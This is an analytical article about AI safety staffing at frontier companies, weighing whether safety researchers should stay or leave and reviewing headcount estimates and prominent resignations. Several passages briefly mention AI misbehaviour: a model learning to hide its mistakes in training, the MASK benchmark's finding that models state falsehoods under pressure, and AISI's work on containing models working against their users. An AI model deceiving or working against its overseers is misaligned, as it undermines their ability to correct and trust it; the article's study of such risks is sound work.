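According to Bengio, American AI companies are hurrying because they want to build self-improving AI before China does, and because each thinks that only it would use such AI morally. He rejects both reasons because he thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, which would leave any restraint to the choices of individual employees.

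Bengio also warns them against fooling themselves. Bengio admits in the letter to having played down colleagues' warnings for years to keep doing enjoyable work. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic may face a similar temptation. In January Bengio had told Fortune (2026) that both companies believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

The letter grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. It is also a recruitment appeal. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI with more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments, and writes that the organization lacks time and people.

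Bengio's argument works better for capability researchers than for safety researchers. Companies are short of people who can train frontier models, so when such people leave, the next model probably takes longer. If an interpretability researcher leaves, the company may still release the model on schedule but know less about it. Safety researchers can also make a model safer without delaying its release, for example by finding a dangerous flaw and persuading whoever decides on the release to have it fixed.

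*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic. It argues that no company has a workable way to align AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. It adds that a contract might forbid the researcher from taking an important discovery elsewhere.

The contracts are a real drawback of working inside an AI company. The argument about the odds is weaker, because even an improvement too small to notice could justify hiring a thousand more researchers.

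### Lending the company credibility

Respected safety researchers make it easier for a company to hire other people. When Jan Leike, a former co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic for a similar job, Fortune (2024) suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might matter increasingly as companies compete for talent.

A company's reputation for safety can attract people who then do capability work. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) says that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew worldwide attention in September 2026, had joined mainly because of its reputation for safety. But Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, which is capability work. In this case at least, Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it make more powerful models.

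Safety researchers can try to keep others from trusting the AI company they work for too much. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he worries that the move will signal more approval of the company than he feels. So he states that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build it.

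Nobody who reads the essay could mistake it for an advertisement, but many more people will hear only that a well-known writer on AI risk has joined Anthropic. They may reasonably take that as a good sign about the company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, reached a larger audience by publicly agreeing with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because key staff who were staying endorsed the warning. Employees who stay and endorse such warnings do more than lend the company credibility.

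Others are more cautious. At least a quarter of the 1,376 people who signed an open letter asking for AI development to slow down did so anonymously, according to Deseret News (2026). One obvious possible reason is fear of their employers. An employee who stays and keeps quiet lends the company credibility without warning the public.

### Safetywashing

Critics also say that much safety research is capability research under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this claim in *Safetywashing*, a title that plays on "greenwashing" and refers to presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

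They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. This combination captured about three quarters of the variation, so they used it as a general capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

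The correlation with general capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and about as high for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. It was much weaker for a common test of social bias. It was strongly negative for a test of knowledge useful in making weapons, where more capable models scored as more dangerous.

These correlations probably arise mostly because greater capability improves safety scores, since a model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions. They don't show that safety research makes models more capable. But a company could fool itself or others about its progress on safety. A safety team judged by TruthfulQA could meet its target by waiting for the pretraining team to finish a bigger model, and the company could report the higher score as an achievement in safety.

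*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) later identified a safety problem that making models larger doesn't solve. It separated honesty from accuracy by asking a model what it believed and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Researchers therefore need to work on this kind of honesty deliberately, so the 2024 results are better evidence for choosing safety projects carefully than for abandoning them.

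Some safety research may also speed up capabilities. The training method that taught chatbots to follow instructions helps people control models, but it has also arguably sped up the whole field, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but calls the question very controversial. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have worried too much about safety research speeding up capabilities.

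A safety researcher can also end up doing capability work more directly. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety posts to try for other roles instead.

### The case for staying

The most practical reason to work inside a company is access to stronger models, more computing power, better equipment and better-informed colleagues. If a model learned during training to hide its mistakes, an employee could compare versions from different weeks to find out when the behaviour began, while an outsider might see only the finished product, months later. This advantage may be shrinking, now that OpenAI has agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations work on its premises.

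Employees can also influence how a company trains its models. Carlsmith helps write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and very few people have a say in that. He acknowledges the strong objection that most of the danger may come from models that disobey such documents, however well written. He took the job anyway, partly because he expects the document's content to matter in ways that nobody has foreseen.

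Sometimes the influence reaches other companies. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying precautions to a model's abilities apparently prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But all three have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, so it is unclear how much such influence is worth when safety becomes expensive. Carlsmith himself is wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would badly hurt its business.

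Many safety researchers also fear what would happen if they left. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

The writer Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to whole companies. In November 2026 he argued against the idea that companies worried about AI should stop on their own and that their employees should quit, whatever their role and whatever competitors do. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. He argues that without one, humanity's chances depend heavily on having people who care about alignment at the companies that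 build the most powerful AI, and that the race would go on without those people if they all quit.

Mowshowitz accepts that a pause may fail and that someone should prepare for that, but he thinks moderate calls to stop would probably help even then, though he isn't sure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects more strongly. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that a plan in which the "good" companies go as fast as they can to have time for safety later is practically the same as the plan of people who simply want to win. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander repeats that the first choice is a pause that includes governments, and the second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies.

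Employees can also ask their company for something other than racing or shutting down. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop capability research, move its capability researchers to alignment and product work, and resume if no other company follows. Safety researchers already at the company would be useful for this plan because someone has to direct the researchers who are new to alignment.

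### When leaving is better

Whether a safety researcher should stay at an AI company depends on what would happen if they left. The gain from staying is the value of their work minus the value of their replacement's, after subtracting from each any harm the work does by also advancing capability.

Suppose a researcher does safety work worth 100 points a year. The results also help colleagues build more powerful models sooner, which does 25 points of harm, so the work is worth 75 points overall. A replacement would do safety work worth 60 points and cause 15 points of harm, for a net 45. The researcher adds 30 points a year by staying.

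At an independent organisation, the same researcher would have less access and produce only 60 points, with no spillover. Someone else would have produced 35 points in that job, so moving there adds 25. Staying is slightly better, but the answer changes easily:

| What changes | Researcher's net output | Replacement's net output | Gain from staying | Better choice (moving adds 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
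| Nothing | 75 | 45 | 30 | Stay |
| Replacement produces 90 points | 75 | 67.5 | 7.5 | Leave |
| Replacement is careless and does 40 points of harm | 75 | 20 | 55 | Stay |
| Company can't fill the post | 75 | 0 | 75 | Stay |
| Spillover is 60% of output for both | 40 | 24 | 16 | Leave |
| Spillover is 120% of output for both | −20 | −12 | −8 | Leave |

Leaving becomes better if the replacement can produce more than about 67 points with the original spillover, or if spillover exceeds 37.5 percent of output with the original replacement. In the last row, the work does more harm than good, so the researcher should leave even without another job, and a less productive successor would be better.

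People who stay because someone worse would replace them are thus making a claim about their colleagues and competitors for the job. That claim may well be true. As 80,000 Hours points out, being offered a job is some evidence of being better at it than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies can't find all the people they want. This gives good safety researchers a reason to stay, but it also gives capability researchers who think their work is dangerous a reason to leave, because the company would struggle to replace them.

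The credibility a researcher lends the company matters most when the researcher is famous. If a well-known name helped the company recruit capability researchers and so did 10 points of harm, the gain from staying would fall from 30 to 20, and leaving would be better. An equally good but unknown researcher would have a stronger case for staying. But a famous employee can also do more good by criticising the company in public, as Hubinger did.

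The value of moving is just as uncertain. Government institutes pay less than AI companies and find it harder to recruit, so a post there might otherwise stay empty. In that case, the researcher in the example would add 60 points by moving, twice as much as by staying. Outside research can also be ahead of company practice. When the British government's AI Security Institute began studying how to contain models that might be working against their users, no developer had such defences, according to *Reflections on AISI*, so the institute's researchers had to simulate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring for this purpose.

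Benton moved to METR for a different reason, which was to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. Benton doubts that governments will restrain these companies while nobody outside can see what is happening at the frontier. If this effort succeeded, it would make every company's safety work more effective, including that of the colleagues who stayed.

The 80,000 Hours guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, concludes that "it's complicated". It recommends some safety, security and policy jobs at AI companies, and advises against most other jobs there unless the applicant really trusts the leadership. It advises people who do join to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, though Anthropic probably wouldn't want its employees advised to be ready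 to leave.

This arithmetic doesn't cover a mass departure, which Bengio's letter would cause if everyone it addresses agreed. Suppose 100 researchers like the one in the example left together and the company could find only 20 replacements. It would lose 6,600 points of safety work a year. If each leaver still added 25 points elsewhere, which is optimistic when 100 people are looking for jobs at once, they would make up 2,500. Leaving would be right only if their departure slowed the company down, or moved governments to act, by enough to outweigh the remaining loss of 4,100 points.

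## How many people work on safety

The best-known count of safety staff is in Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

AI companies rarely publish how many people they have working on safety, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Estimates for a single company can differ more than tenfold.

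### Counting people from outside

Olson calls the count "a rough estimate", and Mentat notes that the method is undisclosed. The biggest uncertainty is what Olson treated as a safety job. Alignment researchers, abuse analysts, policy staff and testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses could all qualify. A count of all four groups might be several times as large as a count of alignment researchers alone.

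The combined figure also hides large differences between companies. Mentat mentions reports of two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI. The Verge also reported about 200 for OpenAI in its article on Zico Kolter's testimony in Musk's court case. If all these people met Olson's definition, only about 170 of the 373 would be left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which critics often accuse of neglecting safety, would have more safety staff than the other two combined. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the 200 includes kinds of work that Olson left out.

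Total staff numbers are uncertain too. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post inspired by Olson's column, puts OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 in March 2026. Two hundred safety staff would be 4.4 percent of that. The post adds that OpenAI planned to employ 8,000 people by the end of the year, so it would need about 356 safety staff to keep the same share.

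Intelligibberish puts Anthropic's headcount at only about 1,500, which is probably much too low. Pasricha's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, had already put it above 2,000 in November 2025. Palazzolo's later version of the chart, also titled *Anthropic*, put it at around 3,000 in May 2026. A safety team of 100 would be 6.7 percent of 1,500 employees but 3.3 percent of 3,000, so an outdated total can double a company's apparent safety share.

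A 2025 count of the whole AI safety field lists 15 full-time equivalents of technical safety work at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. The total is 85, while Olson's count implies about 370 for the same three companies.

Most of this gap probably comes from how safety staff are defined. The 2025 count includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety research or interpretability, which leaves out most safeguards and compliance staff and anyone who spends only part of the week on safety. Its author estimated team sizes from the companies' research agendas and publications, so the count also misses people whose work isn't published. When a reader questioned the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the author conceded that they might be underestimates.

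Hiring can't explain much of the difference, because OpenAI would have had to add 185 safety staff in well under a year to get from 15 to 200. It is much more likely that both figures are roughly right but cover different groups of people.

The definition also affects the estimated share of safety researchers who work at the big AI companies. The 2025 count found about 620 people doing technical safety work worldwide, and the three companies' 85 researchers would be about a seventh of them. Replacing the 85 with Olson's 370 raises the companies' share to about 40 percent. That is probably too high, because it uses a wider definition of safety work for the companies than for everyone else. The worldwide total is also rough, since readers thought dozens of organisations were missing and the list includes one research group twice.

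### What the companies disclose

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time equivalent technical staff they had on each team focused mainly on technical safety research. It told them to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish work on the safety of current products from longer-term research.

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. Its Safety Center has "10+" technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as filters and preventing users from bypassing the model's restrictions. In the narrow sense of safety, it might be that none of them count as safety staff.

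OpenAI answered with a list of eight "subteams and projects", including mechanistic interpretability, alignment evaluations and "safety oversight & control". Readers can't derive a headcount from this list because one person may work on several projects. OpenAI also listed Preparedness and dangerous capability evaluations separately, although their work overlaps.

Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team and safeguards teams, and said it had others. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. The published answers to this question include none from Google DeepMind, and xAI did not return the survey.

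A team may be much smaller than its name suggests. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which was supposed to ensure that the company's work benefited humanity, had seven members when OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish. It is debatable whether all seven were safety staff, because someone who explains the company's mission to colleagues may do useful work without making any model safer.

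The companies may have good reasons to withhold team sizes. A rival could use the figures to decide whom to recruit, and a company that has spread safety work across many teams may not know how many people do it. But a company with an embarrassingly small team would also prefer to give names without numbers, so outsiders can't infer much from the missing numbers.

Anthropic had to disclose its total staff in its registration filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that the company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. This is probably the most reliable total for any of the companies, because misleading investors in such a filing risks legal trouble. But it includes all employees, from interpretability researchers to salespeople, and not just those who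 work on safety.

Anthropic is growing so fast that a safety headcount even a few months old is hard to compare with its latest total of 5,300 employees. The company had only about 3,000 employees as recently as May 2026. The 40 researchers in the 2025 safety count would be less than 1 percent of the latest total, but Anthropic may have hired more safety researchers since then.

Reorganisations can also distort the count. Suppose Olson's count included all 90 or so people on the AI responsibility team that Google moved out of Google DeepMind. Repeating the count after the move would lower the four-company total from 373 to 283, and the safety share from 3.4 to 2.6 percent, even if all 90 people were still doing the same work at Google.

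### Job postings

Open jobs are easier to count than staff because companies have to advertise them. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, categorized the roles that leading AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest group at both companies. Its share had risen from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI over the previous year.

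Much of this growth came from technical staff who help customers use AI. Their share of open roles rose from 5 to 11 percent at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. These jobs might appeal to some engineers who could otherwise test models or build safeguards, so sales teams could compete with safety teams for staff as well as money.

Denain and Hutcheson found 21 roles at OpenAI connected with designing its own chips, which they put at 3 percent of the company's listings. OpenAI therefore had about 700 open roles, and based on their percentages, about 50 of these were in research and nearly 200 in sales and related work. The analysis has no separate category for safety, so the 50 research roles might include many safety jobs or hardly any.

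Denain and Hutcheson warn that one posting for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. Postings also cover only the jobs a company wants to fill, not the people who already work there. A company that recruits researchers through personal contacts, or hires a whole founding team back from a startup, may never advertise those jobs. Research may therefore make up a smaller share of postings than of hires.

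Still, the postings suggest that a falling safety share need not mean that a company has become less interested in safety research. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, of whom 750 are researchers, and that 100 of the researchers work on safety. It then grows to 5,300 employees, as Anthropic did, and 12 percent of the new people are researchers. If it assigns the new researchers to safety in the same proportion as before, the result is as follows:

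| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 3,000 | 5,300 |
| Researchers | 750 | 1,026 |
| Safety researchers | 100 | 137 |
| Safety share of all staff | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Safety share of researchers | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The company has 37 more safety researchers, and they make up the same share of its research staff as before. But their share of all staff has fallen by about a fifth, so someone who knew only that figure would think safety had become less important to the company.

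### Publications

Published papers show what at least some employees have been working on. In a study covering January 2020 to March 2025, Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers and 2,157 other generative AI papers from five companies. Safety and reliability therefore made up about 15 percent of the companies' papers, compared with about 12 percent at the six universities in the study.

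Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, because a joint paper is weak evidence of how much work any one institution did. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper. After this adjustment, OpenAI had only 64 papers on generative AI in general and Anthropic had 62. Such low totals for companies with thousands of employees suggest that they don't publish most of their research.

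Companies probably publish a larger share of their safety research than of their capability research. A new way to train a better model is valuable to competitors, so a company has a strong reason to keep it secret. It has less reason to hide a method for detecting deception, and publishing one may improve its reputation. Counting publications would therefore probably overstate how much of a company's research is on safety.

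Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 400 capability researchers, and each produces one paper's worth of results a year. The company publishes 80 percent of the safety results but only 20 percent of the capability results. Outsiders see 80 papers of each kind and might conclude that half the research is on safety, when the true share is 20 percent. If the company then published only 10 percent of its capability results, the safety share of its papers would rise to 67 percent even though its staffing had not changed.

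This problem makes trends in publications hard to interpret. An analysis from January 2026 covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. Its author used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's clearly fell.

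The decline at Anthropic, surprising given its reputation, may be largely an artefact of where the company publishes. The analysis used Anthropic's main research page and missed posts that appeared only on its alignment blog. A reader listed 15 such posts, and there were more. Adding them to a sample of 86 could change the trend considerably. The author also suggested that Anthropic's safety research might have kept its share while the people working on products such as Claude Code became more vocal.

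The comparison between companies is even weaker. Google DeepMind's index lists scientific papers, including many on subjects unrelated to Gemini, whereas the other two samples consist of posts the companies chose to put on their websites. A paper on proteins by a Google DeepMind biologist lowers the company's measured safety share without taking anyone away from safety work on Gemini. The statistical uncertainty is also large, since the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

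Publications are more useful for showing which safety problems companies discuss in public. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to bias has declined. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and invented facts, compared with 6 percent of universities' papers.

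A low number of papers on these harms could mean that few company employees work on them. But as Strauss and colleagues point out, companies also have commercial reasons not to publish evidence that their products mislead people or give bad medical advice. Outside researchers lack the usage data they would need to study such harms properly. The low number is therefore a better reason to ask for access to that data than to conclude that nobody at the company is studying these harms.

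### The choice of denominator

The figures below are the most useful for judging how many people work on safety. Some count people and others count job postings or papers, so they shouldn't be averaged.

| Source | Date | Finding | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, according to Mentat | March 2026 | 373 safety staff among 11,000+ at four companies (3.4%) | Unclear which jobs count |
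| The Verge | 2026 | About 200 at OpenAI | Unclear which jobs count |
| Count of the safety field | 2025 | OpenAI 15, Google DeepMind 30, Anthropic 40 | Misses part-time and unpublished work |
| Future of Life Institute | 2026 | 10+ at Z.ai | Covers product safety only |
| EconoTimes | September 2026 | About 5,300 staff of all kinds at Anthropic | No separate safety figure |
| Denain and Hutcheson | March 2026 | Research is 12% of open roles at Anthropic, 7% at OpenAI | Postings differ from hires and staff |
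| Strauss and colleagues | 2020 to March 2025 | About 15% of five companies' papers concern safety | Much capability work is secret |

Olson's 3.4 percent is the easiest of these figures to misread because it is a share of all employees. Olson contrasts safety roles with the money companies spend on making their systems more powerful, but most of the other 10,600 or so employees may not do that work, since they include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Comparing safety researchers with all researchers would show how companies divide their research staff.

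If a quarter of the 11,000 employees are researchers, and all 373 safety staff are among them, then safety staff make up 13.6 percent of the 2,750 researchers, or about one for every six capability researchers. That percentage is about four times their share of all employees.

The one-quarter figure for researchers' share of staff is an assumption. If researchers made up 40 percent of staff, the safety share would fall to 8.5 percent, and if they made up 15 percent, it would rise to 22.6 percent. Some of the safety staff may not be researchers. If 150 of them were abuse analysts or policy specialists, the remaining 223 would make up 8.1 percent of the 2,750 researchers.

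Even 13.6 percent is well short of the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues proposed for safety. If the same share applied to people, the four companies would need about 917 of their 2,750 researchers on safety, which is 544 more than they have at 13.6 percent. To reach that number without hiring, they would have to move nearly a quarter of their capability researchers. That is a large change, but much smaller than the tenfold increase in safety researchers that 3.4 percent might seem to require.

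The share of all staff who work on safety also depends on how a company organises its business. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, as Denain and Hutcheson note, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own salespeople. Two companies could each have 1,000 researchers, including 100 on safety. If one also employs 3,000 people in sales and other work, while the other leaves that work to its parent company, safety staff make up 2.5 percent of the first company and 10 percent of the second.

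The use of contractors can also affect the share of a company's staff who work on safety. xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, the work of writing and grading examples for training models. Most of its rivals seem to outsource this work. Filling those jobs with employees would lower xAI's safety share, while a rival's share would be unaffected because its contractors don't count as staff.

Neither total is a very good denominator for safeguards work. A team of 50 abuse analysts might be enough for a product with a million users and far too small for one with a billion, regardless of how many researchers the company has. The number of users or reported cases per analyst would be more informative.

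### What a company would have to publish

A company could make its safety share comparable with other companies' by publishing a short table once or twice a year. It would need to give its total staff and research staff on the same date, say who it counts as a researcher, and list contractors separately. A subsidiary such as Google DeepMind would also have to say which work its parent company does for it.

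The company would then report its number of safety staff in full-time equivalents, with separate figures for research on severe risks, testing for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and compliance. Readers who use "safety" in the narrow sense could take the first figure, and others could add the figures together. Work that serves both safety and capability, such as training models to follow instructions, should have its own line.

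A count in full-time equivalents would have to reflect how people spend their time. The Future of Life Institute's survey puts each person under one main team, which prevents double counting but misses people who do a little safety work alongside another job. Managers could estimate how much time goes to safety by asking a random sample of employees what they worked on in a given week. Employees might exaggerate their safety work if they knew the company wanted a high figure, so it would be better for an outside auditor to ask them.

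Each report should also recalculate the previous year's figures under the current definitions. Otherwise, moving 90 people to another department would look like a cut, and relabeling an existing product team as "safety" would look like new hiring. Reporting the number of unfilled safety posts would also help readers distinguish a shortage of researchers from a decision to hire few.

Companies could easily produce most of this, because they already know whom they pay, which team each person belongs to and which posts are open. Estimating how much time people spend on safety would take more work, but even headcounts by main team, with clear definitions and a common date, would be better than anything OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI has given the Future of Life Institute.

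## What resignations and departures show

AI companies publish so little about their safety teams that former employees are among the few public sources on how those teams work. One of them, Jacob Coxon, reached more than 100 million people overnight with his posts about leaving Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But people leave AI companies for many reasons, and few of the best-known former employees complained about how many people or chips safety work gets.

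### The reasons people gave

| Who left | Company and date | Job | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Authority, pace |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-head of Superalignment | Compute, culture |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | Culture |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT |
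| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Pace |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Head of transparency work on the safety team | Pace, culture |

Nobody in the table gave a staff shortage as the main reason for leaving, though Leike came closest. Fortune (2024) reported that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities and thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Lawfare, he also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". More staff would not have solved that problem. If 30 researchers share a fixed number of chips, hiring ten more cuts each person's share by a quarter.

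Kokotajlo complained mostly about authority, so a bigger safety team with no more influence would probably not have reassured him. He told Goldman that people who thought mainly about AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what risk research it published. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, but soon rehired him, and three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. For Kokotajlo, that "sort of sealed the deal". He also believed that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and wasn't ready for it.

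Several people left AI companies in one week of February 2026. Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, fits Tech Brew's account in *One exit after another* of the departures as safety staff leaving over ethical concerns, but most of the others do not. Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT and feared it would give the company strong reasons to break its own rules. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of xAI, posted friendly farewells, while Musk suggested he had pushed them out.

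Even Sharma, who planned to study poetry after leaving, wrote little about staffing in his letter. According to The Decoder, he described several "interconnected crises", of which AI is only one, and complained that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Those pressures might include doing safety work with too few people, but they could equally be about deadlines or honesty.

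Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure didn't reduce Anthropic's safety staff and, if anything, very slightly raised their share of the company's researchers. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. In that race, researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners". His warning is therefore mainly a forecast, not a report of a shortage he had seen. It deserves attention because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

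Robinson was much closer to the daily work of safety staff. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

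OpenAI responded that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same week the company shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its own safety tests. In this case, safety work stopped a planned release. This doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can hurry too much and still stop a model that fails.

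Complaints about pace bear on staffing because a team can become understaffed without losing anyone if the company releases models more often. Tech Brew counted more than 20 model updates from OpenAI in a year. Suppose ten reviewers can check 20 releases a year thoroughly. If the company moves to 30, each release gets a third less of their time unless the company hires five more reviewers. The backup that Robinson wants would also require more staff. If a second group had to repeat every check independently, the company would need 20 reviewers for the original 20 releases. It could instead release fewer models, and Robinson's criticism of the sprint suggests that he would welcome that too.

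### OpenAI's dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni did not choose to leave OpenAI, so their case is better evidence of what the company will tolerate than of how safety staff feel. The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed the three over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The researchers denied the allegation in an open letter a week later.

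The next day, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that this amounted to a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of the violations, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

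Both sides could be telling the truth. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule because it hinders an investigation, and the company might enforce the rule without objecting to the researcher's opinions. To judge between them, an outsider would need to read the messages and know whether OpenAI fires capability researchers for similar breaches.

Three departures would be a small loss if OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, as The Verge reported, but a fifth of the 15 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. The effect on their former colleagues may be more serious. If a researcher who used to ask METR questions directly now consults a lawyer first, the safety team gets less done with the same number of people.

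The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. METR was among those OpenAI let in in November, so it seems unlikely that the company fired Korbak to keep METR out, though it may still have wanted tighter control over what METR heard.

In a similar dispute in January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. Tech Brew notes that she had just opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The timing is only weak evidence of retaliation, because a safety executive's job includes objecting to risky features and almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection.

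### Comparison with ordinary turnover

The best-known figure for departures from a safety group comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety in 2024 and that only about 16 of them were left by late August. He thought those who left were "sort of individually giving up" rather than coordinating.

Employees of technology companies change jobs often, so losing 14 people out of 30 in about eight months may be less unusual than it sounds. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports retention rates for several AI companies, which the venture capital firm SignalFire calculated for "employees hired over the last two years".

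It is not entirely clear from this description what the rates measure. OpenAI's rate of 67 percent might mean that 67 percent of new employees are still at the company two years after joining. Eight months is a third of two years, so the share who stay for eight months would be the cube root of 0.67, or about 87.5 percent. A team of 30 would then lose about four people in eight months.

The rate might instead mean that 67 percent of everyone who joined during the past two years is still there. If they joined at a steady pace, they started one year ago on average. Losing a third of them in one year implies much faster turnover, and a team of 30 would lose about seven people in eight months.

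| Company | Retention rate | Expected loss if the rate covers two years | Expected loss if it covers one year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 4 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Meta | 64% | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

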